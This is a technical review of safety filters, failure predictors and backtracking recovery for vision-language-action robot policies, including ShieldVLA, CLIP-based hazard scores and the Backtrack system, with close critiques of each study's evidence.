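A filter could reduce collisions by avoiding every object, including those the sentence doesn't forbid. To check for this, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene and named only one as forbidden. They drove the arm towards the forbidden object in one run and towards the other object in another. A good filter stops the arm from touching the forbidden object but lets it touch the other. They repeated the test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which appeared in the critic's training.

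| Task and objects | Hits the named object | Touches the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Safe Grab, unfamiliar | 52% | 60% |
| Safe Wipe, familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Safe Wipe, unfamiliar | 56% | 70% |

On Safe Grab with familiar objects, the 48-point gap shows that the sentence affects the results. With unfamiliar objects, the gap shrinks to 8 points, which could easily be chance if each rate comes from 50 runs. The filter still prevents some contacts with unfamiliar objects, but there is little evidence that it distinguishes the object the sentence forbids from the others. On Safe Wipe, the gap is small with familiar objects and about the same with unfamiliar ones.

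The encoder of $\pi_{0.5}$ has probably processed many pots and boxes, so the critic's training may well be the problem. A critic trained on only three objects can memorize three pairs of name and appearance without learning how names relate to objects in general. A linear probe could test whether the features contain the information needed to match the name "moka pot" to the right object.

Unfamiliar colors caused no trouble with three blocks, where the order was correct in 82% of episodes. With four blocks, they lowered the rate from 64% to 44%. Shape was harder. When the two loose blocks had the same color and could be told apart only by the word "cube" or "cylinder", the order was correct 62% of the time. Tabbara and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter uses shape, but picking one of the two blocks at random would be right about half the time.

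The researchers also hoped that one critic could handle several constraints in a single sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". The Safe Grab and Safe Wipe results pool scenes with one and two forbidden objects, with no separate figures for the combined constraints. In the pooled results, the shared-feature critic had fewer collisions than the separate critics on Safe Grab but more on Safe Wipe.

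### Other encoders

A later study from the same group suggests that geometry is one thing some VLA features lack. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a reachability critic on frozen features from HoloBrain-0, a VLA that combines color and depth images into a 3D description of the scene. Across five simulated two-armed robots, the resulting filter reduced collisions from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots included in training and to 49.8% on a robot left out. A version with features from X-VLA, which has no explicit 3D positions, reduced collisions only to 50.4% and 53.8%, and halved task success. That version also had less information about the arm's shape and used different commands to move the arm, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference.

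HoloBrain-0's features describe a single moment and don't directly encode speed, which in the example above decided whether the arm could stop. The group therefore added the velocity and other properties of each arm segment. On the robot left out of training, collisions hardly changed (49.8% with these inputs and 49.7% without them), but the average contact force fell from 133.5 to 102.9 newtons.

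Missing information can cause a safety filter to miss violations or to refuse safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, consider two scenes with identical features, where the same action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. A filter must make the same decision in both scenes, and one whose threshold is calibrated on known dangerous actions will usually refuse the action.

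To measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse, they group similar features and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with a dangerous one. If 300 out of 1,000 safe actions do, a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action must refuse at least 30% of the safe ones.

One study compared three designs for a safety filter on a visual navigation task, using a world model, which predicts the results of actions. The first design put a classifier on the frozen features, the second added safety labels to the world model's own training, and the third gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. When all three were held to the same limit on missed dangers, the filter with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. The result comes from one simple task without a VLA, but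 it suggests that features trained for another purpose can be a poor basis for a filter, even when a simulator supplies correct labels.

### ShieldVLA and blindness in the labels

Tabbara and colleagues took their margins from distances in the simulator. On a real robot, the safety of each moment has to be judged another way. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to score each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. It then converts the weighted sum of the scores into a margin $\ell$, using one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened.

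ShieldVLA uses its critic to retrain the VLA, not to filter the VLA's actions. Where $Q$ is above a threshold, training increases the policy's task reward. Elsewhere, training leaves out the reward and changes the policy's action in the direction that raises $Q$. The critic trains at the same time on the policy's latest attempts, and the deployed robot runs without the critic.

The critic receives image features and the proposed action, but not the instruction or the vision-language model's scores. In three of the five test environments, the features come from the VLA's vision encoder, which stays frozen while the critic is trained. In the other two, they come from ordinary image networks, one frozen and one trained along with the critic.

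Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduced the cumulative safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method that trades task reward against a penalty for violations. The reductions in their results table range from 21% to 74% and average about 47%. The table lists ShieldVLA's cost in the simplest environment, a simulated car, as 1.3, but one sentence in the text gives it as zero, which would raise the average to 57%. With either figure, ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five environments, and its success rate was 0.13 higher on average.

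A critic trained this way can miss a hazard for two separate reasons. In the earlier example of the clear glass in the arm's path, suppose the true margin is 6 cm without the glass and −2 cm with it. If the encoder gives both scenes the same features and one scene in ten contains the glass, even a critic with perfect labels learns the average, $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 5.2$ cm, and accepts the movement. Now suppose the features do show the glass, but the model that scores the images fails to detect it. The label is then 6 cm in both scenes, so the critic learns the wrong margin for the scene with the glass.

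If the labeling model cannot see certain failures, the resulting label errors are harder to notice than missing features, because a test set labeled by the same model contains the same errors and the critic will still do well on it. Finding these errors requires an independent record of what happened, such as contact sensor readings.

ShieldVLA's labels are a concern. On a navigation benchmark, the scores separated frames of unsafe episodes from frames of safe ones with a ROC-AUC of only 54.8%. The test partly explains this, since most frames of an unsafe episode may be harmless. But on a wheeled robot, where the simulator provided the true distances, the scores reached only 60.8% on difficult frames before contact, even after a larger model had improved the questions. When Tabbara and colleagues asked the same Qwen3-VL-8B for a simple verdict on single images, it recognized none of 250 violations.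 The best of the eleven models they tried recognized 56%.

Weak labels don't necessarily make the results much worse. In the simulated car environment, a critic trained on true distances led to a success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13, compared with 0.32 and 1.3 for ShieldVLA. That environment is probably easier to score than a kitchen because it has a clear view from above and round obstacles. On the wheeled robot, using a plain collision signal instead of the model's scores reduced the cost from 6.9 to 2.8, but it also reduced the success rate from 0.54 to 0.31.

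The margin in Safe Grab is exact, but it can still miss failures because it covers only the distance from a forbidden object to the arm and to whatever the gripper is holding. If the arm pushes a book into a forbidden wine bottle without touching the bottle, the margin can stay positive while the bottle falls over.

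## Hazard scores from frozen vision-language models, and what they measure

ShieldVLA trains its critic on the judgments of a vision-language model. A simpler approach, without a critic, is to measure how closely a camera image matches a written description of danger. If that worked, it could warn a robot without needing any recorded failures.

Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming of Iowa State University wrote three papers on hazard scores in 2026, and the later two undercut the first. *Seeing Before Colliding* (June) claimed that the image-text model CLIP can detect danger before a collision. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September) re-examined the system and found no evidence of this. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October) found that the score does change shortly before a collision, but mostly follows the general scene that the captions describe.

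The September paper doesn't cite the June one, although both describe a system with the same name and share many training results. The October paper cites the September one but not the June one. All three study simulated vehicles, not VLAs. The policies act on numerical measurements, and only the scoring model processes images.

### From captions to a score

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors. For an image vector $x$ and a caption vector $t$, the cosine similarity is

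$$\cos(x,t) = \frac{x\cdot t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a racing simulator, Tetteh and Fleming wrote four captions about safe driving, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The margin is the difference between the average similarities to the two groups:

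$$m = \frac14\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{safe}}\cos(x,t) \;-\; \frac14\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{danger}}\cos(x,t).$$

A low margin is meant to indicate danger, and the captions determine what counts as danger. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, for track, barrier and grass. Image A shows a car heading for a barrier and has the vector (2, 2, 1). Image B shows a car drifting onto the grass and has the vector (2, 1, 2). Both vectors have length 3, so a safe caption about the track, (1, 0, 0), has a similarity of 0.67 to both images.

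If the danger caption mentions a barrier, (0, 1, 0), its similarity is 0.67 to A and 0.33 to B. The margins are 0 for A and 0.33 for B, so A ranks as more dangerous. If the danger caption mentions grass instead, (0, 0, 1), the margins swap and B ranks as more dangerous, although neither image has changed.

When all vectors have length 1, the margin equals $x\cdot w$, where $w$ is the average embedding of the safe captions minus the average embedding of the danger captions. The margin is therefore a linear probe on frozen features, but its weights come from eight captions instead of labeled rollouts.

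### The claim of anticipation

The June system uses the score in constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy must collect as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost within a budget. On the racetrack, each step in contact with an obstacle costs 1, and the budget $d$ is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A standard method, PPO-Lagrangian, gives the cost a weight $\lambda$ in training and raises $\lambda$ when the average cost $J_C$ exceeds the budget. Since the cost is zero until contact, $\lambda$ responds only to collisions that have already happened. Tetteh and Fleming added a second term:

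$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_1 (J_C - d) + \eta_2(\bar c - 0.5).$$

Here $\bar c$ is the similarity to the danger captions, rescaled between 0 and 1 and averaged over a training epoch, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the size of each adjustment. The researchers expected $\bar c$ to rise as cars approached barriers, so that $\lambda$ would grow before many collisions had occurred.

The safe captions contribute a reward bonus of $0.1\,\kappa\, r$ at each step. Here $r$ is the rescaled similarity to the safe captions, and $\kappa$ is a confidence weight, by default

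$$\kappa = |2\sigma(100\,m) - 1|.$$

A margin of 0 gives no bonus, while a margin of 0.025 gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.85.

Tetteh and Fleming tested the system on the racetrack, in a goal-reaching task from Bullet Safety-Gym, and in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator with Easy, Medium and Hard settings. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, with constrained methods that don't use CLIP, and with versions of the system that each lacked one component.

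Their evidence for anticipation included a racing episode in which the danger score rose several steps before the collision, and training curves in which $\lambda$ seemed to rise faster with the new term. A calibrated version of $\kappa$ distinguished contact frames from non-contact frames with a ROC-AUC of 82% on one track and 78% on another. In MetaDrive Medium, catastrophes (episodes that exceeded four times the cost budget) fell from 41% with PPO-Lagrangian to 26%.

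This is weak evidence of foresight. A single episode can be a coincidence, and the ROC-AUC concerns contact at the current step, not a later one. The reward bonus could have produced the MetaDrive result without any warning of collisions. The June paper's ablation also gave little support to the new term, since removing it raised the average cost on the hardest racetrack only from 40.2 to 40.7 ($p = 0.50$).

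### Separating a safety gain from foresight

In September, Tetteh and Fleming showed that the new term was too small to matter. With $\eta_2 = 0.01$ and an average danger score of 0.624, it adds about 0.001 to the gap between cost and budget, whose magnitude is typically about 15. When they replayed the recorded updates of 189 training runs without the term, $\lambda$ never changed by more than 0.0004. The term also averages the score over an epoch of 20,000 steps, so the timing of even a perfect detector's warnings would be lost.

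They then used 180 racing episodes from each of two policies to test whether steps without contact had higher CLIP scores when contact followed within 1 to 40 steps. The ROC-AUC was below 50% in every test, so images were on average less similar to the danger captions before a collision than at other times.

The CLIP margin carries a weak signal of coming failure, though hardly a better one than a count of elapsed steps. Tetteh and Fleming's conclusion that no CLIP score gives advance warning is therefore too strong for the margin. The margin should fall before a failure, and it did, so reversing the score turns a ROC-AUC of 36% into 64%. After correction for differences between episodes, the reversed margin reaches 51–64%, compared with 51–61% for the step count.

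The June paper also reported that only its full system earned a substantial return (31.8) while keeping its cost within budget. Nearly all of that return came from the CLIP bonus, and without the bonus the average return in evaluation was 0.06. In a separate test of six methods, none of 1,000 episodes completed the first of the track's seven stages. The methods that drove furthest had the highest costs, so a low cost can mean that the car hardly moved.

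The choice of baseline determined which method looked safer. The system had catastrophes in 8.0% of racing episodes, compared with 18.3% for PPO-Lagrangian with different training settings and 2.5% for PPO-Lagrangian with closely matching ones. The matched baseline had only two training runs, so that comparison doesn't establish which method is safer either.

The MetaDrive results changed completely under a new evaluation. The table gives the share of episodes with a catastrophe, first for PPO-Lagrangian and then for the full system.

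| MetaDrive setting | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% |

The September evaluation used fixed traffic, started a fresh simulator for every episode, and ran 50 episodes per training run instead of 20. Some of the trained policies also differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Neither evaluation used new scenarios, although the June paper described its scenarios as held out. The simulator divides the requested scenario number by the size of the training pool and uses the remainder to choose the scenario. With a pool of 10,000, requests for scenarios 10,000 to 10,019 therefore load scenarios 0 to 19, which are in the training pool.

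The remaining reduction in catastrophe rate on Hard is 12.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 to 21.8. Nine of ten training seeds improved. But the rate more than doubled on Easy, and the gain disappeared on Medium. Less active driving may explain part of the gain on Hard, where 28.6% of the system's episodes had no cost and little return, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Retraining the system with the same settings changed its catastrophe rate on Hard by 8.2 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

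### The hazard or the captions

For the October paper, Tetteh and Fleming scored racing episodes from policies that had never received the CLIP score, so the score could not have influenced the driving. They compared moments shortly before contact with contact-free moments from the same episodes. In 130 contacts from three policies, $\kappa$ was lower for about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before contact. The drop averaged 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was still between 0.13 and 0.15 when they compared only moments with a similar distance, direction or time to the nearest hazard. With ten policies, the effect was about half as large in standardized units, but still distinguishable from zero.

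They considered two explanations. CLIP might detect the approaching hazard, or its score might fall because the image no longer resembles a racecar on a track, as when the car turns sideways. To tell these apart, they changed the captions and rescored the same stored images. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the similarity to each group of captions changed before contact.

| Captions | Change before contact | 95% interval |
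|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Original danger captions | −0.23 | −0.55 to 0.10 |
| Safe captions, negated | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
| Absurd, such as a racecar made of cheese | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
| Unrelated, such as a bowl of fruit | +0.44 | 0.03 to 0.86 |

Captions describing the car as not driving safely gave almost the same results as captions describing it as driving safely. Captions about a car made of cheese gave a similar but less certain result, while captions about a bowl of fruit reversed the direction. The similarity therefore depends mainly on whether the caption mentions a racecar and a track, and very little on how it describes them.

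The caption vectors help explain this. A safe and a danger caption had an average similarity of 0.883, the same as two safe captions, so the groups hardly differ in CLIP's text space. When Tetteh and Fleming dropped the contrast and averaged the similarity to all eight captions, that average still showed 73% of the margin's drop. They also tried all 70 ways of dividing the captions into two groups of four. The original division ranked third, so the distinction between safe and dangerous contributes something, but two divisions that mixed the categories did better.

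A further test seems to give strong evidence against hazard detection, but it may be flawed. The margin fell by 1.37 standard deviations before contact when the nearest hazard was far away, and by only 0.34 when it was near. A hazard detector's margin should fall more when the hazard is near. But "far" meant more than 0.93 distance units away, with contact at most 15 steps later. In the September tests, constrained policies without CLIP covered only 1.4 to 5.2 units in a whole 1,000-step episode. If the units are the same, few cars could have reached such a distant hazard in time.

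They may have hit something else. The September paper notes that contact with the track's structure also counts as a collision, and the October paper doesn't say whether its hazard distances include the walls. If they don't, many of the "far" cases could be cars about to hit a visible wall. The caption tests are better evidence because they don't depend on these distances.

These results also apply to only one version of CLIP. With a larger version and the same captions, similarity to the danger captions rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact. With the original version, similarity rose by 0.39 when Tetteh and Fleming replaced the eight captions with two short labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". They did not test the negated and absurd captions on the larger version, so it might detect hazards to some extent.

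The scores also depended on the camera position. On the racetrack, only the driver's view showed a clear drop, while in another task, where the hazards were flat discs on the floor, only the overhead views did. Tetteh and Fleming suspected that the discs were hard to see from the driver's position, so they made them 30 times taller. The vehicle could pass through the discs, so its path stayed the same. The taller discs changed the scores, but the overhead view kept most of its advantage.

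A more direct test would make the hazards invisible in the recorded episodes and score the images again. If the score still fell before contact, the visible hazard could not be the cause. None of the three papers includes this test.

### A constant in place of the score

The October paper also tested whether the safety gain on MetaDrive Hard depended on a confidence weight that responds to the current image. Tetteh and Fleming trained one group of policies with $\kappa$ fixed at 0.85, and another with values of $\kappa$ recorded in a different episode. The second control keeps the normal rise and fall of $\kappa$ but removes its connection to the scene.

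| Confidence weight | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 28.1% |
| From the current image | 10 | 19.2% |
| Constant | 15 | 17.6% |
| From another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

The constant worked at least as well as the real score in this sample, and it outperformed training without CLIP ($p = 0.036$). The experiment was too small to show that the constant and the real score are equivalent. Results with the other episode's values did not differ significantly from those of any other group.

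This control fixes only $\kappa$, but the bonus in the September formula also includes the similarity to the safe captions. If that similarity was still computed from the current image, the control left some visual information in the bonus, although the October paper concludes that the gain can arise without any. Holding the whole bonus constant would settle whether it can.

A nearly constant bonus can still change how a policy drives. MetaDrive episodes can end before their limit of 1,000 steps, so a bonus at every step may reward a policy for making episodes last longer. That could encourage the policy to drive more slowly and avoid collisions, though Tetteh and Fleming did not test this explanation.

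They also found no drop in $\kappa$ before contact in 416 collisions on MetaDrive, the simulator with the clearest safety gain, and so no sign that the score gave advance warning there.

### From captions to trained heads

The results with negated and absurd captions don't apply directly to a head trained on rollouts, because it doesn't depend on the wording of eight captions. They are more relevant to critics that receive a written constraint and to ShieldVLA's labels, because both depend on text.

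It is just as hard to infer what a trained head perceives from its results. The head can raise correct and even early alarms without any information about what the robot is about to hit, for example by responding to an arm that has left the camera's view.

Frozen features may contain information about a hazard even when the caption score is poor. The margin measures the image vector along only one direction, which the captions determine, and a trained head could find a more useful one. Zhang and colleagues predicted success on robot tasks with a linear probe on CLIP features. Tetteh and Fleming did not train such a probe on their racing images, so their results don't show whether CLIP's features lack information about the barriers or the captions fail to extract it.

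The invisible-hazard test would also work for a head on a VLA's features. In the earlier glass example, researchers could re-render a recorded collision without the glass. If the head gives the same scores with and without the glass up to the moment of contact, its alarm doesn't depend on the glass.

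## Backtracking after an alarm, and the limits of acting on a predictor

A failure predictor does not have to identify what is about to go wrong if the robot responds to every alarm in the same way. In Landeg and Tambe's Backtrack system (*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, 2026), the arm retraces its recent movement when a head on the frozen features predicts failure, and the unchanged policy then tries again. They tested it only in simulation, on $\pi_{0.5}$, $\pi_0$-FAST and SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million weights.

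### A head with attention pooling

Once per action chunk, the head combines the policy's token vectors by attention pooling, the content-weighted averaging that ReAP's extractor also uses. A three-layer network then turns the pooled vector into a probability that the rollout will fail. The head adds 4 million weights to SmolVLA (0.88% of the policy's size) and 17 million to each of the larger policies (about 0.5%).

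Landeg and Tambe ran each policy on the four standard LIBERO suites and, like SAFE, labelled every frame with its rollout's final outcome. They collected 20,000 rollouts for SmolVLA, 14,000 for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 7,953 for $\pi_0$-FAST. Only 4.8% of the $\pi_{0.5}$ rollouts failed, and failures were much more common in some suites than in others. To train one head that works for all four suites, they sampled the eight combinations of suite and outcome equally.

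Balanced sampling inflates the scores. Suppose half the frames in the training data come from failing rollouts, but only 5% do in normal operation. If the head is well calibrated on the training data, a score of 0.99 in operation corresponds to a failure probability of about 84%, and a score of 0.90 to about 32%. This may be one reason why $\pi_{0.5}$ did best with a threshold as high as 0.99.

### Before and after the language model

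Landeg and Tambe compared three inputs for the head: the tokens that enter the vision-language model's layers, the model's output for those tokens, and that output joined with the action decoder's hidden states. The table gives the ROC-AUC for $\pi_{0.5}$ on held-out rollouts and how many percentage points backtracking added to each policy's success rate on LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10). $\pi_0$-FAST has no separate action decoder.

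| Policy and measure | Tokens entering | Output | Output and action decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, ROC-AUC | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, added success | – | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| SmolVLA, added success | 3.0 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, added success | 5.8 | 7.2 | – |

No location is clearly best for any policy. The ROC-AUC test contained only 135 failures, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. SmolVLA seems to gain more from the output than from the incoming tokens, but the 95% intervals (−3 to 9 points and −1 to 18 points) both include zero.

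For $\pi_{0.5}$, the incoming tokens already hold nearly all the failure information that the head can use on familiar tasks. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the vision encoder of $\pi_{0.5}$ gave the best predictions on unseen tasks. Yu and colleagues found a stronger signal near the action output, but they used linear probes to detect failures already under way. The language model may make visual details easier to extract, but a head with attention pooling probably needs less of that help than a linear probe.

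The high ROC-AUC doesn't show that the tokens describe the scene well, because task identity and elapsed time could both have raised it. The head was trained on rollouts from the same suites, and Landeg and Tambe don't say they cut failed rollouts to the length of successful ones.

### From alarm to second attempt

Backtrack works in four steps:

1. During normal operation, the controller stores each movement the arm actually made. The policy's commands would be a poor record. If the gripper pushes down on the table without moving, reversing the commands would lift the arm by a distance it never descended.
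2. When the head's score exceeds a threshold, the controller discards the policy's actions and replays the stored movements in reverse. It reverses the gripper commands too, so retreating past a grasp reopens the gripper.
3. The retreat ends after a fixed number of steps or, in the adaptive version, once the score drops below a second threshold. The adaptive version also has a minimum and a maximum length.
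4. The policy resumes from the new camera images. The controller ignores alarms for the next 50 steps, and it allows three retreats per rollout.

With $\pi_{0.5}$, the retreat lasts 50 steps. After an alarm at step 300, for example, the arm returns to roughly its position at step 250, and the policy resumes at step 350.

The second attempt can go differently because the earlier arm position is more likely to resemble the demonstrations. It can also differ because the arm returns only approximately to that position, objects may have moved, and a policy that uses flow matching starts from new random noise. The experiments don't separate these causes.

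### Success with and without backtracking

Each LIBERO-Long figure below covers 2,500 rollouts. The arrows lead from the success rate without backtracking to the rate with it.

| Policy | LIBERO-Long | Gain in points (95% interval) | All four suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% → 68.4% | 7.4 (4.5 to 10.3) | 83.3% → 86.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.7% → 96.3% | 1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) | 97.0% → 97.8% |
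| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.3% → 92.4% | 7.1 (5.9 to 8.3) | 91.3% → 93.0% |

Extra time doesn't explain the gains. The versions with and without backtracking had the same time limit, twice the usual one, and retreats counted towards it. Doubling the limit without backtracking raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 points. The gain for $\pi_{0.5}$ is less certain than the other two. Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of the five random seeds, and on the remaining two its gain was 0.7 points.

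They also tested SmolVLA on MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks, using a head trained only on the medium-difficulty ones. All twelve settings they tried raised the success rate from 72.3%, by 2.4 to 5.2 points. This suggests the method works on some unseen tasks, but they don't report results for those tasks separately.

### A clock instead of a predictor

Landeg and Tambe did not test retreats at random or fixed times, so the gain may come more from the retreat than from the prediction. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested fixed-time retreats as a control for a different recovery system, using a frozen $\pi_{0.5}$ on four simulated RoboTwin tasks. Once a time threshold has passed, their full system waits for the arm to stall, and a small trained network then moves the arm for 40 steps. The simplest version replaces the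 stall monitor with a timer and the network with a scripted return to the arm's position 120 steps earlier.

On a task where the robot hits a block with a hammer, the full system raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points from 54.0%. The timer with the scripted retreat raised it by 15.3 points. The experiment wasn't precise enough to show that the two are equivalent, but there was no evidence that the learned parts helped. Pausing the arm changed the success rate by less than two points. On the other three tasks, the full system had no detectable effect.

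The timer is a crude failure predictor. It goes off at 1.2 times the time by which three quarters of successful attempts have finished, so most attempts that reach that point are going badly. A head on frozen features is worth adding here only if it works better than such a timer. It might respond sooner, since Backtrack's first alarm on LIBERO-Long came after about 170 to 230 steps on average, and the longest demonstrations there last about 500.

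Sheng and colleagues also reran the policy from the same starting scenes without correction. On the hammer task, 43.2% of failed attempts succeeded on the rerun, compared with 63.5% with correction. Counting every success with correction as a rescue would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect. Backtrack's reported gains avoid this error because they compare overall success rates, which also account for any attempts that failed because of a retreat.

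### What a false alarm costs

If a fraction $F$ of rollouts would fail and $S$ would succeed, and backtracking rescues a share $c$ of the failures but spoils a share $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$cF - bS.$$

On the LIBERO-Object suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds 99.2% of the time, so turning 1% of those successes into failures would lower the success rate even if every original failure were rescued. On LIBERO-Long, lowering the threshold for $\pi_{0.5}$ to 0.90 with adaptive retreats reduced its success rate by 1.9 points.

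In tests on recorded rollouts, the $\pi_{0.5}$ head caught 80% of failures with a 2.0% false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.99. The false-alarm rate is probably higher in operation, because the running system scores every chunk rather than a sample of frames and so has more chances to raise an alarm. Across 10,000 rollouts with backtracking, only one $\pi_{0.5}$ failure had no alarm.

But many false alarms can be harmless if the response is mild. With $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO-Long, 33.7% of rollouts triggered an alarm, although only 14.7% failed without backtracking. At least 56% of the rollouts with an alarm would therefore have succeeded anyway, yet this setting produced the 7.1-point gain.

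Stopping the robot and resetting the task after each alarm is a harsher response, and it leaves much less room for error because a false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RESCUE*, again in simulation, that even a detector that identified every failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successes before the resets took more time than the alarms saved. The calculation leaves out physical damage, and including it would justify more false alarms.

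### Detecting danger and choosing an action

Backtrack always responds by retreating, so it doesn't have to choose among actions. A safety filter that picks a replacement from several proposed actions has a harder task. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) showed in simulation that a critic can recognise danger well and still be nearly useless for choosing a replacement.

Suppose that in scene A, 14 of the policy's 16 candidate chunks are unsafe, and in scene B only 2 are. A critic that gives every chunk in A a score of 0.9 and every chunk in B a score of 0.1 has a ROC-AUC of 87.5% over both scenes. Within either scene, all its scores are tied, so it can't help the robot choose a chunk.

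Bolla's critics came close to this. He trained six of them on 46,202 decisions of $\pi_{0.5}$, using the simulator to label all 16 candidate actions at each decision. An action counted as unsafe if, for example, it moved an object that wasn't part of the task by more than 5 mm or caused a contact force above 200 newtons. Five critics received the candidate action together with exact object positions, policy features or images, and had ROC-AUCs of 77.8–86.4% over all decisions. The sixth received no candidate action and also reached 86.4%. When the five ranked candidates within a single decision, their ROC-AUC was only 55.1–56.0%.

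Missing scene information can't be the whole explanation, since the critic with exact object positions ranked candidates no better than the other critics did. A lack of useful examples may be part of it, as only 1,641 of the training decisions had both safe and unsafe candidates.

Small errors in object positions can also make it harder to choose a safe replacement plan. Bolla built a filter that tried the candidate plans in an exact copy of the simulator. On LIBERO-10, it raised the share of $\pi_{0.5}$ rollouts without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. He then shifted the objects in the copy. On saved LIBERO-Spatial decisions with a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still detected unsafe plans with a ROC-AUC of 95%, but it chose a safe replacement in only 61% of cases, down from 100%. Random selection would have chosen a safe one in 28%.

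A good default response removes most of the need to rank candidate plans. When the filter considered only two short lifting motions as alternatives to an unsafe plan, its safety rate was within 0.8 points of the full filter's on LIBERO-Spatial and within 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. It still needed the exact simulator to compare the lifts with the original plan. Backtrack doesn't check its retreat this way, so the retreat could itself cause a collision.

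### When the second attempt fails

Moving the arm back does not undo a spill or repair a broken cup. *RESCUE* gives an idea of how often a simple response is enough. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 failed rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT from many points. In 14, letting the policy continue had an estimated success rate of at least 50% from at least one point. Adding a scripted recovery as a second option, in which the robot pauses, releases what it holds and draws back, raised this number to 34. In the other 32, neither response reached 50% from any point, so better timing alone would probably not have saved them.

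When an alarm comes late, the robot has more errors to correct and less time to correct them. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) reports that, in simulations where the robot was deliberately disturbed, starting recovery 40 steps later lowered the success rate from 73.3% to 58.3%.

The policy may also repeat its mistake. Bolla examined 106 decisions at which all 16 candidates were unsafe. Drawing new samples from the same state produced a safe one in only 6% of cases, compared with 76% when the arm moved first. This supports retreating before a retry, although Bolla measured safety over only the next few actions.

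Moving the arm helps less if the policy has misunderstood the scene or the instruction. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that should have opened a drawer but approached a wine bottle. The paper's system raised an alarm and corrected the arm's movement, but the robot still didn't follow the instruction. In another rollout, the policy grasped the wrong object and the system raised no alarm, because it checks for disagreement between two action samples and the samples agreed.

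In the earlier example of the clear glass, the head can't trigger a retreat in time if its features don't represent the glass. If the features represent the glass but the policy doesn't use that information, the head may raise an alarm. The arm then backs away, and the policy may well move it towards the glass again. Breaking that loop requires a different action, such as taking another path or asking a person for help.

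### Results on real robots

Chen and colleagues tested their system on a Franka arm as well as in simulation. It nudges the arm towards a similar moment in a successful demonstration and then lets the policy continue. On three tasks with 20 trials each, successes rose from 46 to 53 of 60 for one policy and from 53 to 57 for another, though either gain could be due to chance.

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on a real two-armed robot. An operator disturbed the objects until part of the task failed, and the robot then had to recover. Success averaged 18.3% without recovery and 76.7% when the robot returned to a position at which an earlier stage of the task was complete. When it rewound only until the alarm cleared, success was 20.8%. Backtrack's adaptive retreat also ends when the score falls, although its minimum length may partly protect it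 from stopping too soon.

Both real-robot systems raise an alarm when planned actions disagree, and *Rewind-IL* uses single-task imitation policies rather than VLAs. These experiments therefore support returning to an earlier position on real hardware, but they don't test a retreat triggered by a head on a VLA's frozen features.
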